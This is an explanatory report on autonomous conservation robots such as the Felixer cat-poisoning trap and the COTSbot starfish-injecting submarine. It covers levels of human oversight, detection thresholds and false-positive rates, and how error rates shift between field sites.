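# Risks of autonomous robots in open natural environments with limited human oversight

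## Robots that act in the wild, and who supervises them

Autonomous robots in open natural environments work among wild plants and animals and respond to what their sensors detect without waiting for an operator's command. Most of them gather data. For example, drones photograph flamingos, a small rover reads the tags of king penguins, and a floating robot shaped like a swan tests water quality. A smaller number inject, poison, trap or cut animals or plants that conservation managers want to remove, usually because people introduced the species and it does damage, but sometimes because a native species has multiplied. A robot's target species is the one its operators want it to act on, and every other species it may meet is a non-target.

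Managers use such robots because pests are hard to find and spread over more land than staff can patrol. The same conditions make the robots hazardous, because nobody is nearby to notice if one poisons the wrong animal at night on a remote track.

### Observing and acting

van Wynsberghe and Donhauser (2017), in *The Dawning of the Ethics of Environmental Robots*, sorted these machines into three types. Robots-in-ecology are robots of any kind that researchers use to study the environment, off-the-shelf drones included. Robots-for-ecology are a subclass that engineers built or refitted for a particular research task, such as Treebot, a small climbing machine for inspecting trees. Ecobots, short for ecologically functional robots, change the ecosystem they work in, either by filling an ecological role (a stand-in predator, for instance) or by helping some natural process along. The types overlap,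 and a machine's use settles where it belongs. Treebot becomes an ecobot once somebody sends it up a tree to remove a pest.

Robots that only observe animals can also disturb them. Van Wynsberghe and Donhauser cite work in which drones came within four metres of mallards, wild flamingos and greenshanks without affecting the birds in 80 per cent of approaches, but black bears and bighorn sheep showed signs of stress when drones flew near them. This harm is less serious than a lethal dose because an animal can recover from a fright.

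The ecobot class is also much wider than the group of machines that can kill. It includes trees bred to draw polluted water out of the ground, tanks of living organisms that clean waste water, and vehicles that inject starfish or sow coral larvae. An assessment of harm therefore has to distinguish machines that do something irreversible to an individual animal from those that do not.

Neither distinction requires a robot to move. Macleod, Reason and colleagues (2025), in *'Bots on the Ground vs Boots on the Ground*, a report on a workshop of British ecologists and roboticists, say that a robot interacts with its surroundings or travels through them, senses them, and carries a computer. They treat the ability to react as critical, which excludes a remote-controlled drone, because a person does the reacting, and an automaton that repeats one task whatever happens around it. A fixed box therefore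 counts as a robot if it senses a passing animal, computes whether it belongs to the target species and sprays only if it does, while a spring trap that closes on anything heavy enough does not count.

### Three machines

The Felixer is a box that stands in one place in the Australian bush, usually beside a track that feral cats use. When its sensors classify an animal as a cat, it sprays poison gel onto the animal's flank. The cat swallows the poison, sodium fluoroacetate (known in Australia as 1080), when it grooms itself. A pass is any occasion when an animal or object comes within range of the sensors, and a false positive is a pass in which the device classifies a non-target as a cat. The Felixer photographs what goes by, and operators can run it in photo-only mode, in which it records what it would have done but does not fire. In live mode, it fires without anyone approving the shot.

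Florida uses robot rabbits to attract Burmese pythons, but people remove the snakes. The pythons reached the Everglades through the pet trade and are a leading suspect in the collapse of mammal populations there. A 2012 survey found that raccoons and opossums had declined by almost 99 per cent in some areas. Each solar-powered rabbit sits in a small enclosure, where it moves a little and gives off the heat and smell of a live animal. A camera with image-recognition software alerts staff when a python approaches, and a contractor can then remove the snake. According to *Desde hace un año, Florida comenzó a utilizar conejos robot*, a September 2026 report in the Peruvian newspaper La República, researchers set out 120 rabbits in 2025, at about $4,000 each. Mike Kirkland, a biologist at the South Florida Water Management District, which runs the project with the University of Florida, cautioned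 in the report against expecting too much yet because this part of the work is just beginning.

COTSbot, the third machine, is an underwater vehicle that roboticists at the Queensland University of Technology (QUT) built to kill crown-of-thorns starfish, which eat coral on the Great Barrier Reef. QUT's project pages list the starfish as an invasive species, but it is native to the reef and does the most damage when its numbers surge, so the control programme aims to thin it out, not eradicate it. Divers once had to inject each starfish ten times or more. In 2014 researchers at James Cook University produced a bile-salt solution that kills with one injection. IEEE Spectrum's *Poison-Injecting Robot Submarine Assassinates Sea Stars to Save Coral Reefs* explained in 2015 that a robot that injects only once does not need to track which starfish it has already treated. The vehicle that followed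 is 1.35 metres long and weighs about 30 kilograms, according to QUT's *Eliminating invasive reef species*. It searches a set area in straight lines, identifies starfish in its camera images and injects them, and it carries enough poison for 200 injections. QUT meant it to kill most of the starfish at a site before divers came a few days later to deal with the rest.

COTSbot remained a proof of concept. It was big and expensive, and only an expert could deploy it, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Sea-Star Murdering Robots Are Deployed in the Great Barrier Reef*. Its successor, RangerBot, came out in August 2018 at half the weight, with a tablet interface that a newcomer could learn in 15 minutes. RangerBot still needed further operational testing and regulatory approvals, according to QUT's *Robot reef protector sees a new way to check Great Barrier Reef health* (2018). The project soon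 changed direction, and by the end of that year Matthew Dunbabin's team had fitted the same platform with a tank of coral larvae, renamed it LarvalBot and tried it on Vlasoff Reef. QUT's *Restoring our reefs and oceans* sets a goal of more than 200 RangerBots in use by 2025 and lists pest control among the platform's proven capabilities.

In 2026 divers cull the starfish. The Great Barrier Reef Marine Park Authority's dashboard, updated in July, describes a fleet of vessels with specialist dive teams and lists no robots among the control methods. In 2025–26 the programme covered 220 reefs and culled 64,879 starfish in 17,528 hours underwater, or fewer than four an hour. Divers in a dense outbreak could kill about 120 an hour even with the older, slower poison, so they now evidently spend most of their time searching.

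This may be part of the reason newer technology on the reef has focused on detection. *The COTS Surveillance System (CSS)* (Bainbridge, Armin and colleagues, 2025) describes a camera sled that a boat tows over the coral while software flags starfish in the images. A dive team then goes in to inject them. The paper mentions automated culling only as something future work might test. Kirkland similarly considers pythons fairly simple to remove but hard to find. On the reef and in the Everglades, software now helps with the search while people still do the killing or removal, whereas the Felixer automates both.

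### Autonomy and oversight

A robot's work in the field has six steps: choosing the site, finding an animal, identifying it, deciding whether to act, acting, and stopping. Autonomy is the share of the four middle steps that the machine carries out without a person's approval. People nearly always choose the site, and that choice determines which non-target species the robot can encounter. A person may switch the robot off, or it may continue until its battery or poison runs out.

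Identifying and deciding are separate steps that are easily confused. Identification produces a label, such as "cat", and the decision applies a rule to that label. The operator can make the rule as cautious as they like. For example, a Felixer in photo-only mode identifies cats exactly as it does in live mode, but its rule is never to fire.

Oversight is a person's ability to approve, stop or later review what the machine does. It is partly independent of autonomy. Requiring a person to confirm each action lowers autonomy by definition, because it gives the person one of the machine's steps. Watching the machine or reviewing its records afterwards does not change who performs any of the four steps.

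| Level of oversight | What the person can still prevent | The three machines |
|---|---|---|
| A person confirms each action | The wrong action itself, if the person recognises the error | Robot rabbits; COTSbot in its first reef trials |
| A person watches and can stop the machine | Later wrong actions, and the present one only if the person reacts in time | COTSbot in its later reef trials |
| A person reviews the records later | A repeat of the error | Felixer in live mode; COTSbot and RangerBot on the untethered missions for which QUT designed them |

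COTSbot appears in every row because its developers reduced their supervision over time. Cosmos' *Robot delivers lethal injection to crown of thorns starfish* reports that at first they checked each starfish it identified and approved each injection. Later they monitored the robot while it worked by itself, presumably with some way to stop it. The same model of robot can therefore pose quite different risks in two deployments, and a description of the hardware does not show which level of oversight applies.

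The top row also covers two different arrangements. COTSbot's supervisors looked at an image on a screen and answered yes or no, whereas the Florida contractor sees the snake in person. If the camera system has misidentified a branch or a native snake as a python, the project wastes an afternoon's drive but no animal is harmed, provided that the contractor can tell the species apart. A supervisor at a screen has only the image, which comes from the same camera that may have caused the software's error.

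### Why oversight is thin in nature

The most obvious reason for limited supervision is distance. The Great Barrier Reef covers 344,400 square kilometres and contains more than 3,000 separate reefs. The crown-of-thorns starfish control programme has five or six vessels and a little over 100 trained crew, according to the COTS Control Innovation Program's *Synthesis & Impact Report 2021–2024* (2025). In 2025–26 the programme covered 220 reefs, about 7 per cent of the total. A robot that needed a crew member beside it would add little to the area the crew can reach.

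Much of the work also happens at night, because crown-of-thorns starfish hide in crevices during the day and come out after dark, when feral cats also do much of their hunting. QUT advertised RangerBot as able to operate at any hour, including in places where a diver would not be safe. Robots are most useful at these hours and in these places, where people are least likely to be watching them.

Communications are also poor. Radio signals carry only a short way through seawater, so COTSbot's developers kept it tethered to a boat with a wifi link for much of the trials so that they could see through its cameras, according to Business Insider Australia's 2016 article *The killer robot hunting down pests on the Great Barrier Reef*. The tether also meant that the robot had to stay near a crewed boat. On land, Macleod and colleagues point to uneven ground, limited power and clutter that makes images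 hard to interpret, along with the risk that someone steals the equipment or a badger wrecks it. A device in remote bush may have no network coverage, so nobody can see its records until somebody drives out to collect them.

In eight field trips, the towed sled on the reef took more than 640,000 images over about 50 hours, or between three and four every second. No person can check images that quickly, so software has to choose which ones a person sees. Even a supervisor who confirms every detection never sees the images that the software did not flag.

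A shortage of staff makes all of this worse, and it is usually the reason for buying a robot. QUT's *COTSbot eliminating invasive reef species* justifies the robot on the grounds that there are too few divers for the starfish hotspots. An ecologist at the workshop that Macleod and colleagues describe saw two broad reasons to use a robot instead of a surveyor, greater efficiency and greater safety. Both gains come from taking a person out of the field, but close supervision requires one there. The towed sled's developers, for example, had hoped that the operator would need to step in only at sudden changes in the terrain. Collision avoidance proved harder than they expected, and Bainbridge and colleagues report that someone still has to monitor the sled continuously.

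Oversight is limited partly by design. QUT counts tethers and "human-in-the-loop operation" (a person taking part in the machine's control) among the limitations of commercial underwater vehicles, and presents RangerBot's autonomy as the way to remove them. That is fair for a survey of bleached coral, where a poor photograph does little harm, but much harder to accept for a lethal injection. Some of the ecologists at the British workshop argued that even inspecting bats with an endoscope, a camera on a thin flexible tube, may always need a licensed surveyor in charge, because a slip could injure or kill the animal.

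Commercial pressure, however, pushes toward less supervision of each robot. QUT also offers a swarming mode, in which one operator controls several RangerBots that work together. Each robot added to the fleet leaves the operator less time to check what any one of them is about to do.

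## How a robot mistakes one animal for another

A robot identifies species indirectly, by measuring traits that tend to differ between them, such as height, walking speed, colour or wingbeat rhythm, and using a rule to turn the measurements into a label. It mistakes another animal for its target when that animal's measurements fit the rule for the target species. If nobody checks the label before the robot acts, the safety of other wildlife depends on how rarely the robot makes this mistake.

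Older Felixer models identify animals by running a fixed set of tests on laser readings. A later model uses a camera and software trained on images, as COTSbot does.

### Four laser beams

An older Felixer does not use its photographs to identify the animal. It relies on four laser rangefinders, each of which sends out a beam and measures the distance to anything that interrupts it. Rickards, Read and colleagues (2022), in *Is the Felixer cat control device safe for marsupial carnivores?*, describe the beams as forming a diamond, with one at the top, one at the bottom and one at each side. The device logs the time of each interruption to the millisecond and calculates the animal's speed from it. It fires only if the readings pass four tests:

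1. The animal interrupts both side beams, the "activation" beams, at the same moment and at about the same distance. A mouse is too short to span them.
2. The top beam stays clear, which rules out anything as tall as a person or an upright kangaroo.
3. Nothing blocks the bottom beam for longer than the legs of a walking cat would.
4. The animal moves at about the average speed of a cat or of a fox, the device's other target.

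Rickards and colleagues tried these tests in Tasmania, with Felixers in photo-only mode, on native predators of roughly the right size. The spotted-tailed quoll, a marsupial carnivore, weighs about as much as a cat but has shorter legs, so its torso probably blocks the bottom beam. The eastern quoll is smaller and would probably reach only one of the side beams. Most quolls also ran past with their legs bunched together or stretched out off the ground, while most cats walked. The Felixers almost never classified either quoll as a target, but they classified Tasmanian devils, which resemble cats in size, shape and gait, as targets in nearly a quarter of passes.

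None of the four tests covers fur, ears or the face, so two animals with the same outline and pace produce the same readings, even if a person could easily tell them apart in the photograph.

### Scores and thresholds

Developers train a camera classifier on many labelled images rather than writing tests for it to follow. A training procedure adjusts the classifier's calculations until its labels mostly agree with the developers' labels. The classifier then scores each new image by how strongly it resembles the target, and the robot acts if the score is above a threshold that people choose.

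In *Robotic detection and tracking of Crown-of-Thorns starfish*, Dayoub, Dunbabin and Corke (2015) used a random forest for the starfish robot. A random forest is a collection of decision trees. Each tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to an image and votes on whether it shows a starfish, and the combined votes give the score. Because the camera moves, the software also follows each candidate from frame to frame. It keeps many guesses at the starfish's position, shifts them with the motion of the picture, and gives most weight to those where the score is high. If a lump of coral looks like a starfish from only one angle, the guesses placed on it should therefore lose weight as the robot passes over.

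The classifier's scores for targets and non-targets overlap. A starfish half hidden in a crevice can score lower than a spiky coral in full view, so no threshold separates them perfectly. Sensitivity is the share of target passes in which the robot recognises the target, and specificity is the share of non-target passes in which it correctly leaves the non-target alone. The false positive rate is the share of non-target passes in which it mistakes the non-target for a target, so a specificity of 99 per cent means a false positive rate of 1 per cent. Raising the threshold improves specificity but reduces sensitivity, and lowering it does the reverse. To improve both, developers need a better sensor or a better-trained classifier.

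Where to put the threshold depends on what each error costs. The scientists who compiled *The CSIRO Crown-of-Thorn Starfish Detection Dataset* (2021), a set of reef images for training and testing detectors, wanted surveys to find every visible starfish, so they ranked detectors by a measure called the F2 score:

F2 = 5 × hits ÷ (5 × hits + 4 × misses + false alarms)

The F2 score counts a missed starfish four times as heavily as a false alarm. That suits a survey, where somebody only has to look at a picture again after a false alarm. It would not suit a robot that injects whatever it detects, for which the weights should probably be closer to the reverse. An engineer who chose the detector with the best F2 score for such a robot would also be accepting false alarms in order to avoid misses.

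COTSbot's designers gave it a third option besides injecting an object or ignoring it. Dayoub explained in Vision Systems Design's *Vision-guided underwater robot to seek and destroy harmful starfish* (2015) that the robot takes a photograph when its identification of a crown-of-thorns starfish is uncertain. In effect, it has a high threshold for injecting an object and a lower one for recording it. In doubtful cases, the robot misses some starfish but avoids wrong injections. It would still inject a non-target that scored above the higher threshold.

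### Thirty months in the Strzelecki Desert

The fullest count of a Felixer's errors in live mode comes from Sturt National Park in New South Wales. Pedler, Read and colleagues (*Operational field trialling of Felixer™ grooming traps*, 2024) ran up to nine devices there between March 2021 and August 2023, for a total of 4,642 trap-nights. A trap-night is one device working for one night.

For the first year the devices stood outside the fences of two reserves that managers keep free of cats and foxes. The researchers then moved them to a neighbouring area of 10,400 hectares. Some cats can enter this area, and managers tolerate a few so that reintroduced native mammals adapt to predators. Twice the researchers also took up to five devices inside one of the reserves to deal with a single cat that had got in. Afterwards they identified what each photograph showed, as far as they could.

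Two of the paper's authors, John Read and Katherine Moseby, hold shares in Thylation, the company that develops the Felixer. Read also founded the company. Both helped with the study's design, monitoring and manuscript but, according to the paper's declaration, took no part in collecting or analysing the Felixer data and did not have final editorial control.

The devices recorded 17,425 events and fired 304 times. Grouping the trial's counts by type gives the following picture.

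| What passed | Passes | Firings |
|---|---|---|
| Feral cats | 1,144 | 292 |
| Foxes | 4 | 1 |
| Kangaroos of all kinds | 1,378 | 9 |
| Greater bilbies | 164 | 1 |
| Mice and hopping-mice | 5,519 | 0 |
| Other and unidentified animals | 2,992 | 0 |
| People and vehicles | 2,662 | 0 |
| Debris, moving plants and overexposed images | 3,562 | 1 |

Pedler and colleagues report a specificity of 99.93 per cent, based on eleven firings in 16,277 non-target passes. The figure is correct, but easy cases make up much of the total. More than a third of the passes were people, vehicles, wind-blown debris or spoiled images, and another third were mice, which are far too small to resemble a cat. For kangaroos, specificity was about 99.3 per cent, so the error rate was nearly ten times the overall rate. The same device would have a lower specificity at a site with fewer mice and more kangaroos, even if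 its error rate for each species stayed the same.

The laser tests can explain each error. All nine kangaroos were moving slowly on all fours and interrupted both side beams, presumably with their backs low enough to pass under the top one. The bilby, a burrowing marsupial with long ears, passed a device where staff had dragged the track smooth to show up cat prints, which may have changed the height of the ground relative to the beams. A device fired the remaining shot at a tumbleweed rolling through a dust storm.

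Missed cats were far more common, since the devices fired in only about 26 per cent of cat passes. Some of those cats had a size or speed that resembled a non-target. The software withheld fire on others because they crossed at an angle, or too fast for the gel to land reliably on the flank, so the firing rate understates how often the devices recognised a cat. Earlier trials elsewhere recorded firing rates of 47 to 82 per cent, and Pedler and colleagues suggest that later software updates made the firing rule more cautious. The company issued 11 updates during the Strzelecki trial itself, so the overall figures combine results from different versions of the software.

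### What a looser setting costs

The laser Felixers have adjustable strictness, much like a classifier's threshold. The trial used both the standard setting and the conservative one, which applies the tests more strictly.

| Setting | Cat passes that led to a firing | Kangaroo passes that led to a firing |
|---|---|---|
| Lasers, conservative | 20–23% | 0.41% (4 of 979) |
| Lasers, standard | 40–43% | 2.25% (5 of 222) |
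| AI camera | 43.9% | None |

Switching the devices from the conservative to the standard setting roughly doubled the chance that they would fire at a cat and increased the chance that they would fire at a kangaroo more than fivefold. Cats and kangaroos passed in nearly equal numbers under each setting, so the firing counts are easy to compare. The devices fired at about 45 cats for every kangaroo on the conservative setting and about 18 on the standard setting.

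These comparisons are rough. Nine kangaroos is a small number, although if the setting made no difference, five or more of the nine would fall under the standard setting by chance only about once in 70 tries. That calculation treats every pass as independent, but one kangaroo may have walked past repeatedly. The standard setting also came into wide use only in the last six months, so the season may explain some of the gap. Pedler and colleagues' counts of cat passes for the separate models and settings add up to 1,229, more than their total of 1,144.

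The AI camera fired at cats slightly more often than the standard laser setting did and never fired at non-targets, though it was tested over a much shorter period of 601 trap-nights. If the result holds up, it is an improvement that adjusting a threshold cannot produce.

A device that stays in one place may detect the same animal many times, so even a low chance of firing on each pass adds up. Suppose that a cat passes five times, with the same independent chance of being shot at each time. The probability that the device fires at least once is 69 per cent on the conservative setting, which fires on about 21 per cent of passes, and 93 per cent on the standard setting. Under the same assumption, a resident kangaroo that passes 20 times has about an 8 per cent chance of being shot at on the conservative setting and 37 per cent on the standard one.

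An animal that fails the tests once tends to fail them again, so real passes are not independent. The devices did not fire at the cat that got into the reserve in 2022 until its seventh pass, 30 days after staff first detected it. Pedler and colleagues think it may have been too small for the height of the sensors. Conversely, a kangaroo that habitually grazes slowly along the same track could pass the tests repeatedly and be mistaken for a target.

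### When the target becomes rare

Specificity describes what happens when a non-target passes. Somebody deciding whether to leave a device running also needs to know how many of its shots hit the wrong animal. In the Strzelecki trial this share of wrong actions was 11 of 304, or about 4 per cent, and it depends heavily on how many cats are around:

share of wrong actions = (N × f) ÷ (N × f + T × s)

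Here N is the number of non-target passes, f is the false positive rate, T is the number of target passes, and s is the sensitivity, defined here as the share of target passes that lead to a firing. In the trial, N × f was 11 and T × s was 293, including the fox. If a control programme reduces the number of cats, T falls, but the other terms can stay the same.

| Target passes | Firings at targets | Firings at non-targets | Share of wrong actions |
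|---|---|---|---|
| As in the trial | 293 | 11 | 4% |
| A tenth as many | 29 | 11 | 27% |
| A hundredth as many | 3 | 11 | 79% |

The devices in the top and bottom rows tell animals apart equally well. Both have a specificity of 99.93 per cent and fire at 11 non-targets in 30 months, but fewer cats pass the device in the bottom row. In the trial, about one pass in 15 was a cat. If that fell to about one in 380, the device would fire at non-targets as often as at cats.

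Inside the trial's fenced reserve, where staff were pursuing one cat at a time, the devices recorded 1,901 events, seven of which were cat passes. They fired twice, once at a cat and once at a bilby, one of the species managers built the fence to protect. Two firings are too few to establish a rate, but one wrong firing is unsurprising, because the overall false positive rate would produce about 1.3 from that many non-target passes.

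As the devices remove cats, each further shot thus becomes harder to justify by the numbers alone. At the start, the devices fire at about 27 cats for every non-target. With a tenth as many cats, the figure drops below three. A manager might reasonably continue anyway, because one cat inside a reserve full of reintroduced mammals can matter more than dozens outside it. But a manager who badly wants to remove the last cat also has a reason to loosen the rule, which raises f when T is at its lowest. Inside the reserve, the researchers used the standard setting and an even less strict one called aggressive.

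The calculation assumes that other wildlife passes as often as before and that the remaining cats are as easy to recognise as those already removed. The second assumption is probably too optimistic, because a programme first removes the cats that fit its rule, and the survivors are likely to include a larger share of small, fast or wary cats.

### COTSbot's 99.4 per cent

COTSbot's best-known statistic is harder to interpret. In January 2016, Scientific American's *A Starfish-Killing, Artificially Intelligent Robot* reported that the robot correctly identified its target 99.4 per cent of the time in laboratory tests. QUT lists "99.4% accuracy in detecting COTS" among the project's achievements, without mentioning the laboratory. A 2015 IEEE Spectrum article put detection performance at well over 99 per cent and referred readers to the paper by Dayoub and colleagues. In that paper's experiments,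 a robotic arm moved a camera at various speeds and heights over life-size images of starfish on a reef.

*Underwater Drone Hunts Coral-Eating Crown-of-Thorns Starfish*, from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers, explains why the team tested its starfish detector on pictures. An early version that looked for spiky texture stalled at about 65 per cent accuracy, partly because some corals are spiky too. Dunbabin and Dayoub turned to shape, structure and colour, and trained the software first on starfish pictures from the internet and then on footage from divers' cameras. Because live starfish have venomous spines, the team tested the software with 3D-printed models on a fake reef laid out on the laboratory floor. The improved software ignored the models, so the team replaced them with stickers of the divers' photographs.

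Dunbabin told Scientific American that the robot was now good enough to ignore the decoys and target "only live starfish". The tests with stickers contradict the second part of that claim. ASME reports that when Dunbabin set the injector too low, the robot stabbed through the vinyl and left holes in the floor. The software had learned to recognise what a starfish looks like in a photograph, and it detected a sticker as readily as an animal. This is a respectable result for a vision system, but weaker evidence of how the robot would perform on a reef, where light, water and hiding places vary and where it meets other creatures that the stickers may not have included.

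Even in a perfectly realistic test, an accuracy of 99.4 per cent would not show how often the robot reports a starfish that isn't there. Accuracy is the share of all answers that are right, so it combines missed starfish with false alarms. In a test of 1,000 images, 99.4 per cent accuracy means six mistakes. If 500 of the images contain no starfish, the false positive rate could be anywhere from zero, if all six mistakes are missed starfish, to 1.2 per cent, if all six are false alarms. If only 100 images contain no starfish, six false alarms would make the rate 6 per cent. Scientific American's wording suggests that the robot recognised 99.4 per cent of the starfish it was shown. If so, the figure is a sensitivity and gives no information about false positives.

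These possibilities would lead to very different outcomes on the reef. According to the Great Barrier Reef Marine Park Authority's *Crown-of-thorns Starfish Control Program dashboard*, divers culled starfish across 13,210 hectares in 2025–26, at an average of about one for every 2,000 square metres. If, for illustration, each image covers one square metre and no images overlap, the robot would take about 2,000 images for each starfish. It would produce about 24 false alarms per starfish at a false positive rate of 1.2 per cent, and none at a rate of zero. Tracking across several frames should remove many of the false alarms, but the 99.4 per cent figure does not show how many.

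Dayoub told Cosmos that the goal was "to avoid any false positives" and called the detection extremely precise, but the article gives no false-positive rate. ASME later put the robot's accuracy at 99 per cent after several hundred runs, but did not separate false positives from false negatives. The supervised reef trials could have provided this information, since counting the injections that people refused would have shown what share of the proposed injections were wrong.

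### Detectors that report both errors

Bainbridge and colleagues report better figures for the starfish detector on the towed camera sled. They give its recall, which is another name for sensitivity, and its precision, the share of detections that are correct. Their final system found about 92 per cent of the starfish in the test at 93 per cent precision, counting each animal once however many frames it appeared in. If a robot acted on every detection at that precision, 7 per cent of its actions would be wrong.

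The report's summary gives an "accuracy" of 87 per cent for detecting starfish. This matches the peak F1 score for individual images, an equally weighted average of precision and recall. The score is lower than it would be if counted per starfish, mainly because the software can miss a starfish in some frames and still find it in others. The 87 per cent is not directly comparable with COTSbot's 99.4 per cent, which measures a different quantity.

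The 93 per cent precision figure comes from a test with only 61 individual starfish, so it implies about 56 correct detections and four false ones. Starfish were also unnaturally common in the test, appearing in 918 of the 1,499 images, because the team had first searched its photographs for starfish and for the scars they leave on coral. Across all the annotated data, the team marked starfish in about 7,000 images, while the sled took more than 640,000, so perhaps one image in a hundred on a real survey contains a starfish. If false alarms continued at the same rate per image, they would outnumber the starfish by about four to one. The true ratio may be better, since images with feeding scars could be harder than average, but precision would still be below 93 per cent. When the sled is in use, a crew member looks at each detection and can dismiss the false ones.

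A robot that kills an unexpected species has not necessarily misidentified it either. On 14 July 2026 Tornyol, a Paris start-up, released footage of its mosquito-hunting drone destroying a moth, which was the intended target. Popular Science's *Mosquito-killing drone blasts bloodsuckers to bits* describes the company's founder, Alex Toussaint, releasing the moth into a small white room before the drone attacks. Digital Camera World's *This fully autonomous AI air-to-air killer drone is a big step* quotes his announcement celebrating an "air-to-air kill of a flying moth". The headline of ECOticias' *A Paris startup backed by Y Combinator says its bug-hunting drone completed* (2026) could nonetheless give the impression that the drone had mistaken the moth for a mosquito. The drone uses sonar to tell insects apart by their wingbeats, but a chase with one moth in an empty room does not show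 how often it would mistake a bee for a mosquito in a garden.

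## Why a robot that works in one place fails in another

A change of setting is a difference in species, ground, light or season between the place where developers built and tested a robot and the place where it works. A robot that made almost no mistakes during testing can make many in a new setting, even if no part of it breaks. For example, the rule it uses to identify cats may distinguish them from every other animal in a desert, but not from an animal that lives only in wetter country. New ground or weather can also distort the measurements that the rule depends on.

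Researchers have counted the errors of the laser-guided Felixer in several Australian landscapes, so its performance can be compared across them. The device uses lasers to check an animal's body measurements. According to *Factors affecting the use of feral cat control tools* (Robley, Woodford and colleagues, 2022), a report from a Victorian government research institute, a target must be between 230 and 460 millimetres tall and more than 250 millimetres long, with over 60 millimetres of clear space under the belly. How safe this rule is depends on which other animals in the area have those proportions.

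### From the desert to Tasmania

*Effectiveness of the Felixer grooming trap for the control of feral cats* (Moseby, McGregor and Read, 2020) describes a trial at Arid Recovery, a fenced desert reserve in northern South Australia. For 41 days in February and March 2018, the researchers ran 20 Felixers in live mode in a 2,600-hectare paddock, on vehicle tracks, creek lines and dune crossings that cats tend to use. About 50 cats lived there, along with rabbits and two reintroduced marsupials, the bilby and the burrowing bettong. A neighbouring paddock with cats but no Felixers served as a comparison.

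The Felixers fired in 33 of 43 cat passes and at none of the 1,024 non-target objects. The team had decided beforehand to accept non-target firings of up to 5 per cent. It wanted a low limit so that managers could use the devices near towns or threatened species.

But most of those 1,024 passes were easy to classify. Birds made up 358 of them, and two of the 20 devices recorded more than three-quarters of the birds, largely because a few kinds kept standing in front of the sensors. Another 165 were burrowing bettongs. A photograph in Robley and colleagues' report shows that a related bettong is short enough to walk under the side beams. The rest included people, vehicles and lizards. Earlier photo-only tests on the same reserve had also produced almost no errors, so the live trial mainly confirmed what the researchers already knew about that site.

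The University of New South Wales drew a broader conclusion in its press release, published on the science news site Scimex as *Felixer, the grooming trap, works to control feral cats*. The university cited a 100 per cent success rate in telling cats from other animals and inferred that the poison does not accidentally harm native wildlife. John Read, the Felixer's inventor, was more careful and described testing in many different habitats and conditions as the next step.

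Rickards and colleagues, Read among them, tested the device in Tasmania between January 2020 and January 2021, always in photo-only mode. They chose some of their nine field sites because devils or quolls were plentiful there, and others because land managers were considering Felixers for them. They also put devices in two wildlife parks, where captive animals of various ages and sizes supplied many passes in a short time, and added quoll data from a reserve in New South Wales. After discarding people, vehicles, moving plants and anything they could not identify, they had 4,376 passes by vertebrates. These are the results for the main native mammals:

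| Animal | Passes | Share classified as targets |
|---|---|---|
| Tasmanian devil | 528 | 23.1% |
| Common wombat | 25 | 12% |
| Eastern grey kangaroo | 45 | 6.7% |
| Tasmanian pademelon (a small wallaby) | 329 | 1.8% |
| Bennett's wallaby | 896 | About 1% |
| Spotted-tailed quoll | 507 | 0.19% |
| Eastern quoll | 154 | 0% |
| Eastern bettong | 39 | 0% |

The devices also recognised cats less often, on 48 per cent of passes compared with 77 per cent in South Australia, so sensitivity and specificity both fell. A passing devil was nearly half as likely as a passing cat to trigger a firing. A live device would therefore fire at as many devils as cats if devils passed it slightly more than twice as often.

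The exact rates are uncertain. Only three of the 25 wombat passes produced an error, so the true rate could plausibly lie anywhere between about 3 and 31 per cent. Many of the devil passes may come from a few captive animals walking back and forth. At the wild sites, by contrast, the researchers identified 38 devils by their markings and saw only two of them more than once. The devices also ran on the loose "aggressive" setting for all but one week, and Rickards and colleagues had too few passes on the conservative setting to tell whether it would spare devils. But the loose setting cannot explain the missed cats, because it should catch more of them. Nor can it explain why the same devices classified devils as targets over 100 times as often as they did spotted-tailed quolls.

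### Which animals look like a cat to a laser

Rickards and colleagues had expected quolls to be at high risk, so they made them a focus of the study. The spotted-tailed quoll weighs about as much as a cat and hunts in the same places, but its short legs and bounding gait kept it from being mistaken for one. The result seems solid because a separate trial in New South Wales recorded more than 4,000 quoll passes without an error. Devils have longer legs than quolls and walk more like cats.

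People therefore can't reliably predict the Felixer's errors by judging which animals look alike. Robley and colleagues, for example, found that it had classified superb lyrebirds as targets three times. Lyrebirds are ground-dwelling birds with very long tails, and none of the laser tests checks for feathers or the number of legs.

The Victorian trial also found that Felixers mistook European hares for targets, an error that the earlier work had given managers reason to discount. Between September 2021 and January 2022, Robley and colleagues ran Felixers in photo-only mode at four sites, from coastal scrub to alpine plains. They put eight devices at three of the sites and four at the other for 16 to 33 days, on the conservative setting. The devices classified non-targets as targets 52 times in 614 passes, and 47 of those errors involved hares on the Bogong High Plains. Tightening the rule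 does little for an animal whose size and shape fit it well, and almost a quarter of all hare passes (47 of 197) led to an error, about the same rate as for devils in Tasmania under a less strict rule.

Rickards and colleagues saw one error in 11 passes by hares or rabbits. They advised caution about that figure because the sample was tiny and because the Felixer's national database showed almost no errors in 4,895 such passes. But the database combined hares with rabbits, which are much smaller. If most of those passes were by rabbits, the combined figure could have hidden a high error rate for hares.

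Robley and colleagues' summary has a similar weakness. They counted five errors in 417 passes by all other non-targets, which is 1.2 per cent, although the report prints 0.12 per cent. They call the device highly target-specific, yet 52 of the 88 firings it would have made, or 59 per cent, were at non-targets. They also left location out of their statistical model because they saw no reason to expect the error rate to differ between sites, even though nearly all of their errors came from one species at one site.

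Hares are pests in Australia, so a manager may not mind losing some. But a Felixer holds only 20 cartridges, and mistakenly firing at a run of hares could leave it empty when a cat arrives. Rickards and colleagues raise the same concern about seasons when rabbits are abundant. A device that suits a site in a dry year might therefore work badly there after good rain.

Even for one kind of animal, the error rate varies between trials. Felixers classified kangaroos as targets in about 0.7 per cent of passes in the Strzelecki Desert, 1.6 per cent of 8,419 passes in the national database, 4.2 per cent in an earlier study cited by Rickards and colleagues, and 6.7 per cent in Rickards and colleagues' own study. The last figure is based on only three errors, and the software and settings changed between trials, so location alone may not explain the tenfold difference. Still, a manager who relied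 on any one of these figures could badly misjudge the error rate at the next site.

### Kangaroo Island and the wet tropics

Another early success came from Kangaroo Island, off the South Australian coast. Natural Resources Kangaroo Island's *Successful toxic trial of grooming traps complete*, written by staff of the island's cat eradication programme, describes six weeks with six Felixers in live mode on a single farm. The devices fired at 13 of the 20 cats they encountered and left other animals alone in more than 1,300 encounters. The announcement does not break these encounters down by species, so it is unclear how many involved animals with proportions similar to a cat's.

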